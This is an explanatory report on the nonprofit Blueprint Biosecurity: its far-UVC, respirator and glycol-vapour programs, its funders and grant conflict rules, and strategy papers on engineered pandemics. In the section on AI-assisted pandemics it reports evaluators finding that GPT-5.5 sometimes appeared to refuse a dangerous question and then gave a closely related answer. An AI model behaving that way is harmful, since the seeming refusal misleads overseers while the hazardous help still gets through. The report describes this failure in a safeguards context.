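# Blueprint Biosecurity's place in the biosecurity and catastrophic-risk community

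## What Blueprint Biosecurity does and the field it works in

Blueprint Biosecurity is a tax-exempt 501(c)(3) nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that works on defences against airborne pandemics. Jacob Swett founded it in 2023 and remains its executive director. Its three established programs cover far-UVC (ultraviolet light of about 200 to 235 nanometres, which can inactivate airborne germs while people are in the room), personal protective equipment (PPE, mainly respirators), and glycol vapours, which disinfect room air chemically. In 2026 it also moved into detection. Its call for proposals, *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*, offers up to $5 million for better ways to find unexpected pathogens by metagenomic sequencing (reading all the genetic material in a sample).

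Swett has a doctorate in nanotechnology from Oxford and worked as a research scientist at the defence company Lockheed Martin. After COVID-19 he helped shape the Apollo Program for Biodefense, a plan from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense to overhaul American pandemic defences. Blueprint's team page, in a March 2026 copy at Longterm Wiki, describes the nonprofit as continuing that work in the US and abroad.

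The organization is small, though its exact size is uncertain. The nonprofit database Cause IQ listed 10 employees and about $3.1 million in expenses for 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity 990*. Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity*, a machine-written summary and a weaker source, gives a staff of about 16 by 2025, up from four in 2023. On either figure, Blueprint has too few people to do much laboratory research itself, so it relies on getting others to do it.

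### How the three technologies work

A person with an airborne infection breathes and coughs out small particles that carry the pathogen. These can stay in the air of a room for minutes or hours, and other people inhale them. Far-UVC light and glycol vapours inactivate the pathogen in the air, and a respirator filters out the particles before the wearer inhales them. Unlike vaccines, which need a known target, these defences work even if nobody knows which pathogen is in the air. People in the field call them pathogen-agnostic.

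Far-UVC lamps usually hang from a ceiling or wall, and most contain krypton chloride, which emits light at 222 nanometres. The light damages a microbe's genetic material, leaving it less able to survive and multiply. Conventional germicidal ultraviolet does the same, but it can injure skin and eyes, so building managers keep people out of its path. Far-UVC penetrates tissue much less. According to Longview Philanthropy, which funds some of Blueprint's safety research, the outer layers of the skin absorb most of it, and the cells there have no nucleus, so they have no nuclear DNA to damage.

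The best-known efficacy figure comes from a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber. Far-UVC cut the concentration of airborne bacteria there by 98.4 percent, which a Blueprint employee, in Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, equates with 184 extra air changes an hour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends at least five in workplaces. The two numbers describe one result. In a well-mixed room with a steady source of germs, the concentration settles at

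C = G / (V × k),

where G is the rate of release, V the room's volume and k the total rate of removal in air changes per hour. If ventilation supplies k₀ and the lamps add k₁, the lamps cut the concentration by the fraction k₁ / (k₀ + k₁). With k₁ at 184, a cut of 98.4 percent implies about three ordinary air changes an hour. The same formula shows steeply diminishing returns. Lamps that added only 20 air changes to that chamber would still remove 87 percent of the germs. So a real installation could fall far short of the chamber result and remain useful, provided the air mixes well. The formula has little to offer two people talking face to face.

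Evidence from real buildings is much thinner. *The impact of far-UVC on pathogen reduction in healthcare facility built environments* (Anderson, Lott and colleagues, 2026) found 14 eligible studies in a search that ran to September 2025. Twelve were short tests that took samples just before and after exposure, and only four of the 14 measured air. The largest effect was a ten-million-fold reduction of a test virus in bathroom air after 45 minutes. But a 74-day comparison in a bathroom that stayed in normal use found no significant difference from standard cleaning, in air or on surfaces. Its confidence intervals were so wide that they excluded almost nothing, and the result is weak evidence of failure. All 14 studies counted microbes rather than infections. Anderson and colleagues also found a randomized trial that tracked hospital infections, but both arms received far-UVC, so they could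 not use it to judge whether the lamps work.

The safety questions about far-UVC lamps concern eyes and indoor air. US occupational limits for eyes are about three times stricter than those for skin, and Longview Philanthropy notes anecdotal reports of eye discomfort above certain levels, without signs of lasting harm. The lamps also make small amounts of ozone, which reacts with vapours from cleaning products and fragrances to form fine particles. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* reports a series of experiments on this problem in a conference room. At a 2023 workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, Blueprint's far-UVC director Richard Williamson sat on a panel about the "unintended chemistry" of germicidal ultraviolet. Longview Philanthropy considers the lamps too expensive at present for a significant fraction of indoor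 spaces, and its main remaining uncertainty is how much they would slow the worst future pandemics.

Respirators are the most familiar of the three. The wearer breathes in through a filter, which in a US-certified N95 must stop at least 95 percent of test particles. Air also leaks in around the edges, so the seal against the face can matter more than the filter. Reusable models with a flexible, rubber-like facepiece tend to seal better and last longer, but they are bulkier and make speech harder to understand. The protection needed depends on the threat. A respirator that lets in a tenth of the surrounding particles cuts the wearer's dose tenfold, which may be enough for a brief encounter with a seasonal virus but far too little for a nurse who spends a shift among patients with something much more infectious. Nobody has settled what workers would need against a pathogen near the worst that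 is biologically feasible, or whether they would tolerate wearing it all day.

In the 1940s, researchers at the University of Chicago tested glycol vapours by releasing propylene glycol or triethylene glycol into air at concentrations too low to see. The vapour condenses onto airborne droplets until the glycol in them is concentrated enough to inactivate the microbes. It moves with the air, so it reaches corners that a lamp leaves in shadow, and a building might need little more than a vaporizer to use it. Humidity changes how well the process works, which makes laboratory results hard to apply to ordinary rooms. The larger uncertainty is whether the vapour is safe to breathe for years. Theatres use the same compounds in stage fog at much higher concentrations, and some performers have reported irritated airways, but those reports don't establish whether a far lower dose would be safe for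 children in a classroom every day.

### From roadmap to research

For each technology, Blueprint Biosecurity's staff review the literature, interview specialists, and publish a technical roadmap called a Blueprint, from which the organization takes its name. The roadmap identifies the obstacles to adoption, and the organization then funds or coordinates the missing research.

The far-UVC Blueprint is the fullest example. Blueprint released the 266-page document as a preprint on 10 March 2025, after two years of work and conversations with hundreds of experts. It asked for public comment for a month and published the final version in June. As the Blueprint employee explains the document's diagnosis in Works in Progress, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires trials before a company may sell a drug, but anyone can buy a far-UVC lamp and hang it in an office. Because no regulator vouches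 for the lamps, cautious institutions hold back without the kind of evidence a regulator would have demanded. No manufacturer will pay for that evidence, since every competitor would profit from a successful trial, and academic groups each pursue their own questions.

This diagnosis comes from an organization that proposes to fill the gap, but the review by Anderson and colleagues gives it some independent support. Ten of the 14 studies they reviewed disclosed a conflict of interest, usually because a manufacturer had paid for the work or supplied the lamps. Companies evidently do support research, but it tends to consist of short tests of contamination rather than trials large enough to persuade a health agency. The diagnosis is weaker on price. Good trial results alone would not make the lamps affordable, and Longview Philanthropy expects companies to do most of the engineering needed to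 bring the price down.

The research plan is modeled on the stages of drug development. Work comparable to Phase I and II trials would establish what doses real rooms need and fill the remaining gaps in knowledge about biological and chemical effects. Phase III would be cluster-randomized trials, in which researchers randomly assign whole buildings or wards, rather than individuals, to receive the lamps or go without. The document also includes estimates of costs and benefits. In a conference abstract about the roadmap, Swett places far-UVC alongside traditional measures for indoor air rather than presenting it as a replacement.

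The PPE Blueprint, *Towards a Theory of Pandemic-Proof PPE*, came first, in 2024. Blueprint Biosecurity wrote it with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that has since become part of Deloitte. The report found that users struggled with designs that often reduced their protection and made their work harder, and that the requirements for equipment against a "feasible, worst-case pathogen" were poorly characterized. The aim is to protect vital workers, who have to keep turning up during a pandemic. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, cites the report in its case for funding policy advocacy on next-generation PPE. Governments are part of the obstacle because they have large health-security budgets but, in Founders Pledge's view, neglect the most consequential threats.

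### The Airborne Infection Resilience program

In March 2025, the month of the far-UVC preprint, Blueprint announced a five-year program called Airborne Infection Resilience, or AIR. It has three parts: a randomized trial in about 50 settings, a set of safety studies, and guidance for institutions, including a proposed study by the National Academies. (AIR is about clean air. One machine-written summary wrongly calls it an artificial-intelligence initiative.)

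The trial is the hardest part to do well. One lamp covers everybody in a room, so researchers have to compare settings rather than individuals, and people who share a building catch infections from one another. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per setting and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. With 50 settings of 100 people each and a ρ of 0.05, the 5,000 participants would provide about as much information as 840 independent ones. Participants also catch infections elsewhere. If they caught 40 percent of their infections in the building and the lamps prevented half of those, their total infections would fall by only 20 percent, and the trial would have to detect that smaller effect. A disappointing result could therefore mean that the lamps do little or that the trial was too small.

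In January 2026, Blueprint was still looking for a trial design. It had put out a call for a protocol, called Far-UVC for Infection Reduction. Nnadi (2026), a prospective applicant, wrote *Request for feedback on FIR EOI (Far-UVC protocol)* to ask other researchers for advice on a plan to use nasal swabs as the main measure of infection. Swabs can detect infections without symptoms, which a count of sick days would miss. It is unclear whether any setting has since enrolled participants.

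The supporting studies are further along. In its first call for safety research, Blueprint asked for experiments on the exposure at which eye irritation begins, what causes it and how quickly it passes. Research on air quality was to follow. According to UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025), Blueprint also chose research teams for its EXHALE awards to test far-UVC's potential in schools, hospitals and public spaces, with initial results due in mid-2026. No results appear to be public.

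Work on guidance has suffered the biggest setback. The National Academies were studying whether and how to run clinical trials of far-UVC light, at 222 nanometres, against respiratory infections. The study's committee was to consider which settings suited a trial and what safety and efficacy criteria a trial should meet, which are close to the questions AIR needs answered. On 23 April 2025, weeks after Blueprint announced AIR, the US Department of Health and Human Services told the Academies to stop all work on the study, and no report came out. The department was the only listed sponsor, so this may not have been the study Blueprint proposed. Its cancellation still removed the most likely source of advice from a body that hospitals and school districts already trust.

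### The surrounding field

The organizations around Blueprint have different roles. The clearest example of a funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good, including reducing the risk of global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended $900,000 for Blueprint's general support. Government funding can be much larger. The US health research agency ARPA-H is spending $150 million on technology for healthy indoor air, as Zimmer and Gutman (2026) reported in the *New York Times*. That is roughly fifty times what Blueprint spent in all of 2024.

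Detection groups look for outbreaks before doctors notice them. SecureBio's detection division, which sequences wastewater and nasal swabs, helped Blueprint write its 2026 call for proposals. Policy centres turn technical work into proposals for government. Blueprint's Swett is a non-resident senior fellow at one of them, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, according to IFP's *Jake Swett*.

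Academic laboratories produce most of the underlying science. David Brenner's group at Columbia University did much of the early work on far-UVC, and Brenner is more confident about it than Blueprint is. His *Far-UVC Light*, a slide presentation that the FDA posted in December 2025, calls the technology a "practical and safe approach" for occupied rooms. Nine months earlier, a Blueprint employee wrote that researchers had not yet produced compelling real-world data on either its safety or its efficacy.

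AI-model evaluators test whether AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon. SecureBio also does this, through a separate division. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), a map of the field for the training organization BlueDot Impact, cites SecureBio's pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as evidence that AI models now outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The paper sorts defences into four layers, Delay, Detect, Withstand and Combat, a variation on the older "Delay, Detect, Defend". Clean air and respirators fit best under Withstand. Blueprint's programs do not include model testing, but Swett is a mentor at MATS, a research training program best known for work on AI alignment. His MATS page, *Jacob Swett*, offers trainees projects on far-UVC, glycol vapours, PPE, nasal sprays, diagnostics and biosurveillance.

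## What grant records and calls for proposals show about its partners

Open Philanthropy is Blueprint's largest known funder, and nearly all of its funding for Blueprint came within four months of 2025. In August 2023, it recommended a first grant of $50,000 for what it called "a new nonprofit". A $900,000 grant followed in October 2024, and then three much larger ones.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
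|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | General support | $50,000 |
| October 2024 | General support | $900,000 |
| May 2025 | Regranting | $7.11 million |
| May 2025 | Policy advocacy | $3.24 million |
| August 2025 | General support over two years | $6.4 million |

The five grants total about $17.7 million, including about $16.8 million from 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Blueprint Biosecurity*, which runs to spring 2026, lists only these five grants from this funder.

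Open Philanthropy was interested in far-UVC shortly before it began funding Blueprint. In June 2023, its *(Request for Information) Evaluation of Germicidal Far-UVC* (2023) invited evidence on the technology's safety, efficacy and adoption. The request closed on 1 August, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Blueprint that month. Blueprint therefore probably didn't have to persuade its main funder that far-UVC deserved attention, though the dates can't show who influenced whom.

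### Dependence on one funder

Blueprint reported revenue of about $2.58 million in 2023 and $1.83 million in 2024. The three 2025 grants total about nine times its 2024 revenue, but that ratio is hard to interpret because the grants serve different purposes.

Blueprint is meant to pass the $7.11 million for regranting on to other organizations. This gives it influence over who does the research, but most of the money shouldn't end up paying Blueprint's own staff. Some of the policy money went to a separate organization, Blueprint Biosecurity Action. US tax law limits how much lobbying a 501(c)(3) charity may do, so some charities set up a sister 501(c)(4) organization, which is not subject to that limit. Coefficient Giving's 2026 biosecurity *Request for Proposals* mentions past support for both Blueprint's 501(c)(4) arm and its policy advocacy. It is unclear how the charity and the 501(c)(4)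 divided the $3.24 million. A 501(c)(4) files its own tax return, so the charity's revenue figures would not include its share.

General support is the best measure of dependence. The $6.4 million general support grant comes to $3.2 million a year if spread evenly over two years. Blueprint spent about $3.1 million in 2024, so the grant alone could have covered all of its spending at that level. Blueprint has grown since, so the share is presumably lower now, but few nonprofits could lose a funder that provides so much of their budget without cutting staff.

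The finances just before those grants were tight. According to Longterm Wiki's *Cause IQ — Blueprint Biosecurity 990*, which copies a summary of the tax filings, Blueprint spent nearly $1.3 million more than it took in during 2024 and ended the year with about $820,000 in assets. That would have covered roughly three months of spending. (The same profile describes Blueprint as a subordinate of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which works on the risks of organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Coefficient Giving lists the two as separate grantees, and the claim is best ignored unless a filing confirms it.)

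The dependence is also recent. Open Philanthropy's $50,000 was about 2 percent of the revenue Blueprint reported for 2023, so most of the founding money came from elsewhere. The reported revenue of $2.58 million looks sound. Grantable, a database that draws on tax filings, reports that Blueprint's assets fell 59.7 percent during 2024, which implies it held about $2 million at the end of 2023. Blueprint would then have spent about half a million dollars in 2023, which is plausible for a new organization with four employees.

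Charities also often record an unconditional multi-year grant as revenue in full when the funder commits to it, rather than spreading it over the grant's term. Blueprint's accounts could therefore show far more revenue in 2025 than in 2026 even if its work barely changed.

Coefficient Giving expected to give more than $100 million for biosecurity in 2026, and the core priorities in its call for applications include PPE, air filters and disinfectant vapours. Far-UVC, Blueprint's best-developed program, and metagenomic detection, its newest, are among the topics that Coefficient Giving is "much less likely to fund". The call was for new applications and does not withdraw any existing grant, and it lists Blueprint's far-UVC work among the things Coefficient Giving has supported. But Blueprint's current two-year grant should run out in about August 2027. If the same priorities hold then, Blueprint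 may need other donors for its far-UVC lamps, or may find it easier to expand its work on respirators and glycols.

### The other donors

Grantable's *Blueprint Biosecurity* lists six donors that reported grants to Blueprint in 2024 tax filings, totaling $1.59 million. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave the most, $915,000, followed by Founders Pledge with $297,000 and Vanguard Charitable with $250,000. Good Ventures, which funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, and Effective Ventures each gave $50,000. Manifold for Charity gave $25,000 to test a solution to the ozone that far-UVC lamps produce.

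The $915,000 may be largely the same money as Open Philanthropy's $900,000. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable both run donor-advised funds, in which a donor recommends a gift but the sponsoring charity is the legal giver, so a filing names the sponsor and not the donor. Blueprint's 2024 revenue exceeds the six listed grants by only about $245,000. Open Philanthropy's $900,000 must therefore either be among the six or belong to another year's accounts.

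The $915,000 exactly equals Open Philanthropy's $900,000 plus a $15,000 advance that Blueprint received in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the money came from those two sources, which is a good reason not to add the $915,000 to Open Philanthropy's total. If it did come from them, Open Philanthropy supplied about half of Blueprint's revenue in 2024.

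Founders Pledge, Good Ventures, Effective Ventures and Manifold for Charity all have roots in effective altruism or close ties to it. The other donors on the list mainly pass on other people's anonymous gifts. So the smaller donors make Blueprint less dependent on one institution, but they don't take it far outside the effective altruism community.

Tallinn's support was modest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommended total of $78,000 for Blueprint, including the advance, from a round worth nearly $20 million. Each of the fund's advisers estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and a computer model turns those estimates into grants. The advisers worked in three tracks. All of Blueprint's money came from the "Freedom" track and none from the main track, which had six advisers. The recommended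 total for SecureBio was $254,000, more than half of it from the main track.

The gap widened a year later, when the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) listed $754,000 for SecureBio and $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a project under the same charity, but nothing for Blueprint. The announcement covers most, but not all, recommendations and does not list unsuccessful applicants. Blueprint may not have applied, having just received $16.8 million from Open Philanthropy.

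Longview Philanthropy also funded Blueprint, through a grant similar to the regranting money but narrower in subject. It paid Blueprint to commission safety experiments from other researchers, with a focus on photokeratitis, a painful but temporary injury to the surface of the eye. Longview had read some of Blueprint's internal notes on the question and found them more informative than anything else available. The usual argument for regranting applies here, since a specialist group can judge a proposal on corneal irritation better than a general funder can.

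### From grantee to grantmaker

Before 2025 Blueprint made almost no grants. Its 2024 tax filing lists only one, $12,500 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security for a workshop on far-UVC. Blueprint may also have paid researchers under contract, which would appear on a tax return as ordinary spending, so the grant figure probably understates its spending on outside work. Even so, the regranting award was more than 500 times the size of that grant, and it made Blueprint a significant funder in a small field.

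The arrangement gives Blueprint's staff a good deal of power over which far-UVC questions get answered, though Open Philanthropy has also funded far-UVC research directly, giving the University of Pretoria $754,525 for a study.

Blueprint limits overhead on its grants to 10 percent of a project's direct costs, so a laboratory that needs $500,000 for staff and equipment can charge at most $50,000 for administration and buildings. Many American universities charge the federal government several times that rate. The cap leaves more of each grant for research, but a university with a higher usual rate has to cover the difference or turn the grant down.

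### The detection call and SecureBio

Blueprint's older programs aim to stop a pathogen from passing between people. Its call for proposals of 2 July 2026, *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*, concerns an earlier step, detecting that a new pathogen is spreading. A stockpile of respirators is of little use until somebody knows when to hand them out. Most surveillance today relies on doctors recognizing symptoms or on tests for known pathogens.

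Blueprint Biosecurity invited proposals in three areas: software that finds known and novel pathogens in sequencing data, better ways to prepare samples in the laboratory, and models of how to run a surveillance system. The software includes tools to flag signs of genetic engineering or sequences that appear to be AI-designed. Blueprint wants most projects to deliver within 12 months and favours open tools and data over proprietary ones. It excluded new tools for predicting how well a pathogen evades immunity or how dangerous it is. Blueprint doesn't give a reason in the call, but such tools could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

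The sample-preparation work shows what is at stake technically. Sequencing machines read fragments of genetic material, and each fragment they read counts as one read. Suppose a sample yields N reads and a fraction p of the population is infected. The expected number of reads from the pathogen is roughly

R = N × a × p,

where a depends on the pathogen and the type of sample. If the software needs a certain number of pathogen reads before it can raise an alarm, there are two ways to catch an outbreak at a lower p: buy more sequencing or raise a.

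In wastewater, bacterial ribosomal RNA often makes up more than 60 percent of the RNA sequences and is useless for most detection. If it made up 60 percent and were all removed, every other sequence would be 2.5 times as common, and monitoring could detect an outbreak at two-fifths of the prevalence on the same budget. For an infection that doubles every three days, that means detection about four days earlier. Removal could also strip out some of the pathogen, and Blueprint asks applicants to check for this.

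SecureBio's detection division helped to write the call and may also supply reviewers. Blueprint points applicants towards public data from two SecureBio projects, CASPER for wastewater and Zephyr for nasal swabs, and names both among the surveillance efforts that funded work should help. It also lists SecureBio's software among the pipelines that applicants might compare. SecureBio therefore stands to gain from good proposals even if it receives no money from the call. That isn't improper in itself. Few groups do this kind of sequencing at scale, and a call drafted without them would probably have been worse, but their involvement is awkward because they are also the most likely applicants.

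Blueprint's conflict rules partly prevent people from shaping a call for proposals to suit their own projects. Anyone who gave substantive written or editorial input on a draft in the 30 days before publication cannot be the principal investigator on a proposal. The rule doesn't cover someone who shaped the scope in May and gave no later input. Someone who edited the final draft could still join a proposal in a lesser role, and a colleague from the same organization could lead one.

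The rules for outside reviewers are stricter. They sign nondisclosure agreements, withdraw from any proposal where they have a conflict, and may not receive funding for Blueprint-sponsored research for 12 months after the review ends. The ban makes trading favours much less tempting, but the call does not specify whether it extends to a reviewer's employer. If it doesn't, a SecureBio scientist could withdraw from judging SecureBio's own proposal and still score its competitors. Because the call has only $5 million to award, low scores for competitors could help SecureBio as much as a high score for its own proposal.

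Only Blueprint's staff choose the winners, and its chief operating officer, who takes no part in the reviews, rules on conflicts of interest. Swett leads the evaluation with Lennart Justen, a non-resident fellow at Blueprint, and it is unclear whether a fellow counts as staff or as an outsider under these rules. Applicants must disclose financial interests in sequencing companies and any personal or professional ties to the people who run the review. Disclosure doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, so the chief operating officer has considerable discretion.

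Blueprint has promised to name its outside reviewers when it announces the awards. This may be the most useful safeguard, because anyone will then be able to compare the reviewers' employers with the list of winners. The gaps in the written rules are not evidence that anyone has exploited them.

Open Philanthropy has also funded both Blueprint and SecureBio, and no conflict rule covers that overlap. Its grants to SecureBio include $4 million in general support over three years, $3.43 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory (SecureBio's sequencing project), and $570,000 for work on early warning. SecureBio has other funders, including the OpenAI Foundation. Longterm Wiki's *Securebio Inc* gives its 2024 revenue as $7.3 million, four times Blueprint's.

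Sharing a funder is weak evidence of a close relationship in this field, because so many organizations share the same one. Open Philanthropy has also given $6.53 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, $5.12 million to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and $4.6 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, whose Apollo Program Swett helped shape. The call is better evidence of a close relationship, because SecureBio's staff worked on it. Blueprint did not state in the call where the $5 million comes from. The 2025 regranting money could cover it, but that is a guess.

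### Far-UVC researchers

Blueprint's clearest funding relationships with outside scientists come from EXHALE (Exposure of Human Aerosols to far-UVC Light for pathogen Elimination). In October 2025, Blueprint announced about $1 million for two teams. A group at the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) under Josh Santarpia is studying influenza and SARS-CoV-2, and a joint team from Emory University and Virginia Tech is studying influenza alone. EXHALE tests far-UVC light on the particles people produce when they breathe, talk and cough, whereas earlier laboratory studies mostly used machine-made droplets, according to UNMC.

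The difference could matter a lot because human respiratory particles contain mucus and proteins. Proteins absorb far-UVC light strongly, so they may shield a virus. The fraction of microbes that survive a light dose D is roughly e^(−sD), where s is their sensitivity. If mucus halved s, a dose that kills 99 percent of a virus in a clean droplet would kill only 90 percent.

In a ventilated room, weakening the lamps' effect matters less when the lamps are strong. With the three ordinary air changes an hour implied by the 2022 chamber experiment, halving the lamps' effect from 184 air changes an hour to 92 would lower the reduction in airborne virus only from 98.4 to about 97 percent. For a modest installation worth 20 air changes an hour, the same halving would lower it from 87 to 77 percent. EXHALE's results therefore matter most for the cheaper installations that a school might buy. The studies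 measure what happens to the virus in the air, so they can't show how many infections the lamps prevent.

The AIR trial is meant to measure infections, and the Far-UVC for Infection Reduction call was a step towards it. Nnadi, the prospective applicant, asked for advice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for that movement. The post is a sign that the call had reached people there, but it doesn't make Nnadi a partner of Blueprint.

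A workshop in February 2024 involved many more people but much looser ties. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Evaluating the Health and Policy Implications of FAR-UV Technology* (2024) describes a private one-day meeting in Washington where 54 experts discussed how well the light works, its effects on eyes, skin and lungs, the chemistry of indoor air, and regulation. Blueprint was one of three sponsors, alongside Effective Giving, which advises donors, and the OSLUV Project, a far-UVC research group. Its $12,500 grant was for this event. Richard Williamson gave opening remarks at the dinner the night before, and Swett attended.

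For Johns Hopkins, then, there is evidence of both funding and collaboration, on a small scale. For most of the other guests, the only evidence is a name on the attendance list. They included officials from the White House, the CDC, the Environmental Protection Agency and ARPA-H, a program officer from the National Academies, and a vice president of the lamp manufacturer Ushio America. Brenner gave the talk on the technology's promise. The guests' attendance shows that they thought far-UVC was worth a day of their time, but not that the meeting led to ARPA-H's current indoor-air program or the National Academies' later study of far-UVC trials.

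The meeting produced a paper, *FAR-UV Technology and Germicidal Ultraviolet (GUV) Energy*, in which Linder, Zhu and colleagues reviewed the research and policy questions around the lamps. All five authors worked at the Johns Hopkins center, and none at Blueprint.

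## What strategy papers say about engineered and AI-assisted pandemics

Much of Blueprint's money comes from people who worry about pandemics far worse than COVID-19, including ones that somebody starts on purpose. Their argument for lamps and respirators has four steps:

1. Biotechnology and AI are giving more people access to dangerous pathogens.
2. Someone could engineer a pathogen that existing tests, vaccines and drugs would miss or fail to stop.
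3. Safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA can fail.
4. Society therefore needs barriers that work against any airborne pathogen, wherever it came from.

### How well each step holds up

The claim about access predates the current AI models. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who co-founded SecureBio, estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates could already follow published instructions for making a virus, but nobody had credibly identified one likely to cause a new pandemic. An advance from a leading laboratory typically took about five years to come within reach of undergraduates, and 12 or 13 to reach high-school students.

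AI may shorten those delays. According to SecureBio, leading models now outscore every human expert it has tested, on questions in that expert's own specialty. But test scores measure knowledge, and making a virus also takes practical skill. Even *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Viral Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an alarming commentary on the risk, treats laboratory experience as crucial. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, interviewed in *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, expects AI to help moderately skilled people most, because beginners still lack too much skill and top experts have less to gain.

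Access also matters only if somebody wants to use it. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The cases show that people try, but not that any of them could have succeeded. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarizes work by Cross and Carus, who argue that better biotechnology doesn't automatically lead governments to start weapons programs. Esvelt would mostly agree, since a state gains little from a weapon it can't aim. He fears small groups that want mass death for its own sake, and the evidence for such groups is a handful of historical cases.

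The best evidence on vaccines concerns speed, and it applies to natural viruses too. Scientists can design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genome, but testing, manufacture and distribution take far longer. American and G7 plans aim for a vaccine in 100 days. Esvelt notes that 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced the omicron variant, it had infected a quarter of people in the US and as many as half of those in Europe.

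Deliberate evasion is harder to judge. In *The Four Pillars* (2025), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity funding at Coefficient Giving, cites the Soviet weapons program, which worked on making pathogens resistant to existing treatments. Scharfman and Strahle go further and expect AI to loosen the trade-offs that limit natural pathogens, such as the one between spreading easily and killing often. They think engineered diseases would probably be at least as bad as the worst natural ones. That is a forecast, and a designer who can't test a pathogen's spread among people has no reliable way to know whether it would work. Snyder-Beattie suspects that medicine could, in theory, counter any biological weapon, but the argument for barriers still holds if the medicine might come too late.

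DNA screening has well-documented gaps. Companies in the main industry group screen their orders but cover only about 80 percent of the market, so as many as one order in five may go unscreened, according to *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Viral Weapons of Mass Destruction*. In 2024, MIT researchers supervised by Esvelt got several suppliers to ship fragments of a historical pandemic virus. AI safeguards also have gaps. In April 2026, SecureBio's evaluators reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then gave a closely related answer.

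Esvelt estimated that universal screening of DNA orders could cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. If that is even roughly right, screening is well worth keeping despite its failures, which are a reason to add physical barriers as well. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall and McQuade, 2026) takes a similarly layered approach, with chapters on prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience.

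The last step of the argument starts from the fact that any pathogen, however many someone could design, has to enter a body, and there are few ways in. Snyder-Beattie considers breathing the hardest route to block, because the lungs have a large surface, people can't stop breathing for long, and food, water and skin are easier to protect. Rich countries have largely beaten waterborne disease but still suffer respiratory pandemics. This is the strongest part of the argument because it doesn't depend on a forecast about AI. It gives good reason to protect the air people breathe, but doesn't settle whether to spend the money on respirators, lamps or something else.

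### Respirators and clean air in three strategies

Esvelt divides defences into active ones, such as respirators, which people have to put on, and passive ones, such as far-UVC lamps, which protect people without any action on their part. In a very deadly pandemic, fear would motivate people to wear protection. Esvelt wants equipment ready for the workers who supply food, water, power, policing and healthcare, who together with critical manufacturing workers make up about a tenth of the US population. Lamps would help when an infection seems too mild or too slow for people to bother with precautions. Esvelt discusses respirators first but doesn't rank them above far-UVC, which he calls "one of our best potential defences" against catastrophic biological threats.

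Esvelt's plan for the lamps depends on more unfinished science, however. Ordinary krypton chloride lamps would probably fail to contain something as contagious as measles, because infection can pass between two people in conversation before the light can work. He suggests a much stronger dose of 1 millijoule per square centimetre every second, from fixtures that switch on when people talk, cough or sneeze. He estimates that people speak for about 6,400 seconds a day. Doing all of it under such a lamp would give them about 13 times the American skin limit he cites, which is 478 millijoules per square centimetre. Some of that talking happens outdoors or at home, but the scheme would still probably need much higher limits and far more efficient light sources.

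Snyder-Beattie's strategy has four pillars: PPE, "biohardening" (making buildings resistant to pathogens), detection, and medical countermeasures. Respirators have a pillar to themselves. Far-UVC shares the second with air filters, glycol vapours and improvised clean rooms, and is mentioned only briefly, while triethylene glycol gets a paragraph. The plan clearly gives respirators priority over far-UVC, though Snyder-Beattie never explicitly ranks them. It calls for 30 million respirators for American workers by the end of 2027, for less than $500 million. For biohardening, it aims to produce, for perhaps $5 million to $10 million a year, a guide that would let ordinary people retrofit a building within two weeks.

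These priorities matter to Blueprint because Snyder-Beattie's program is its largest known funder, and they match the program's 2026 call for applications.

The target of 30 million respirators for $500 million works out at under $17 each, which is below the $20 to $80 Snyder-Beattie lists for reusable half-face models. Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5, so the target could be feasible, but only if cheap models protect well enough.

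The protection a person needs depends on whether people nearby also wear respirators. Snyder-Beattie's target is a protection factor above 100, meaning that less than one particle in 100 gets through. If two people wear such respirators, and the respirators also filter exhaled air, the factors multiply to 10,000. By Esvelt's rough figures for measles, someone who shares a small room with a patient might face 10,000 infectious units. A factor of 100 would let in 100 of them, or about one if the patient wore a respirator too. Esvelt prefers powered respirators, which blow filtered air into the mask and would let in between one and six units even if the patient wore no respirator. Snyder-Beattie puts their price at $600 to $2,500 each. The cheaper respirators with a factor of 100 therefore make sense for two power-station engineers on the same shift, but much less for a nurse with coughing,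 unmasked patients.

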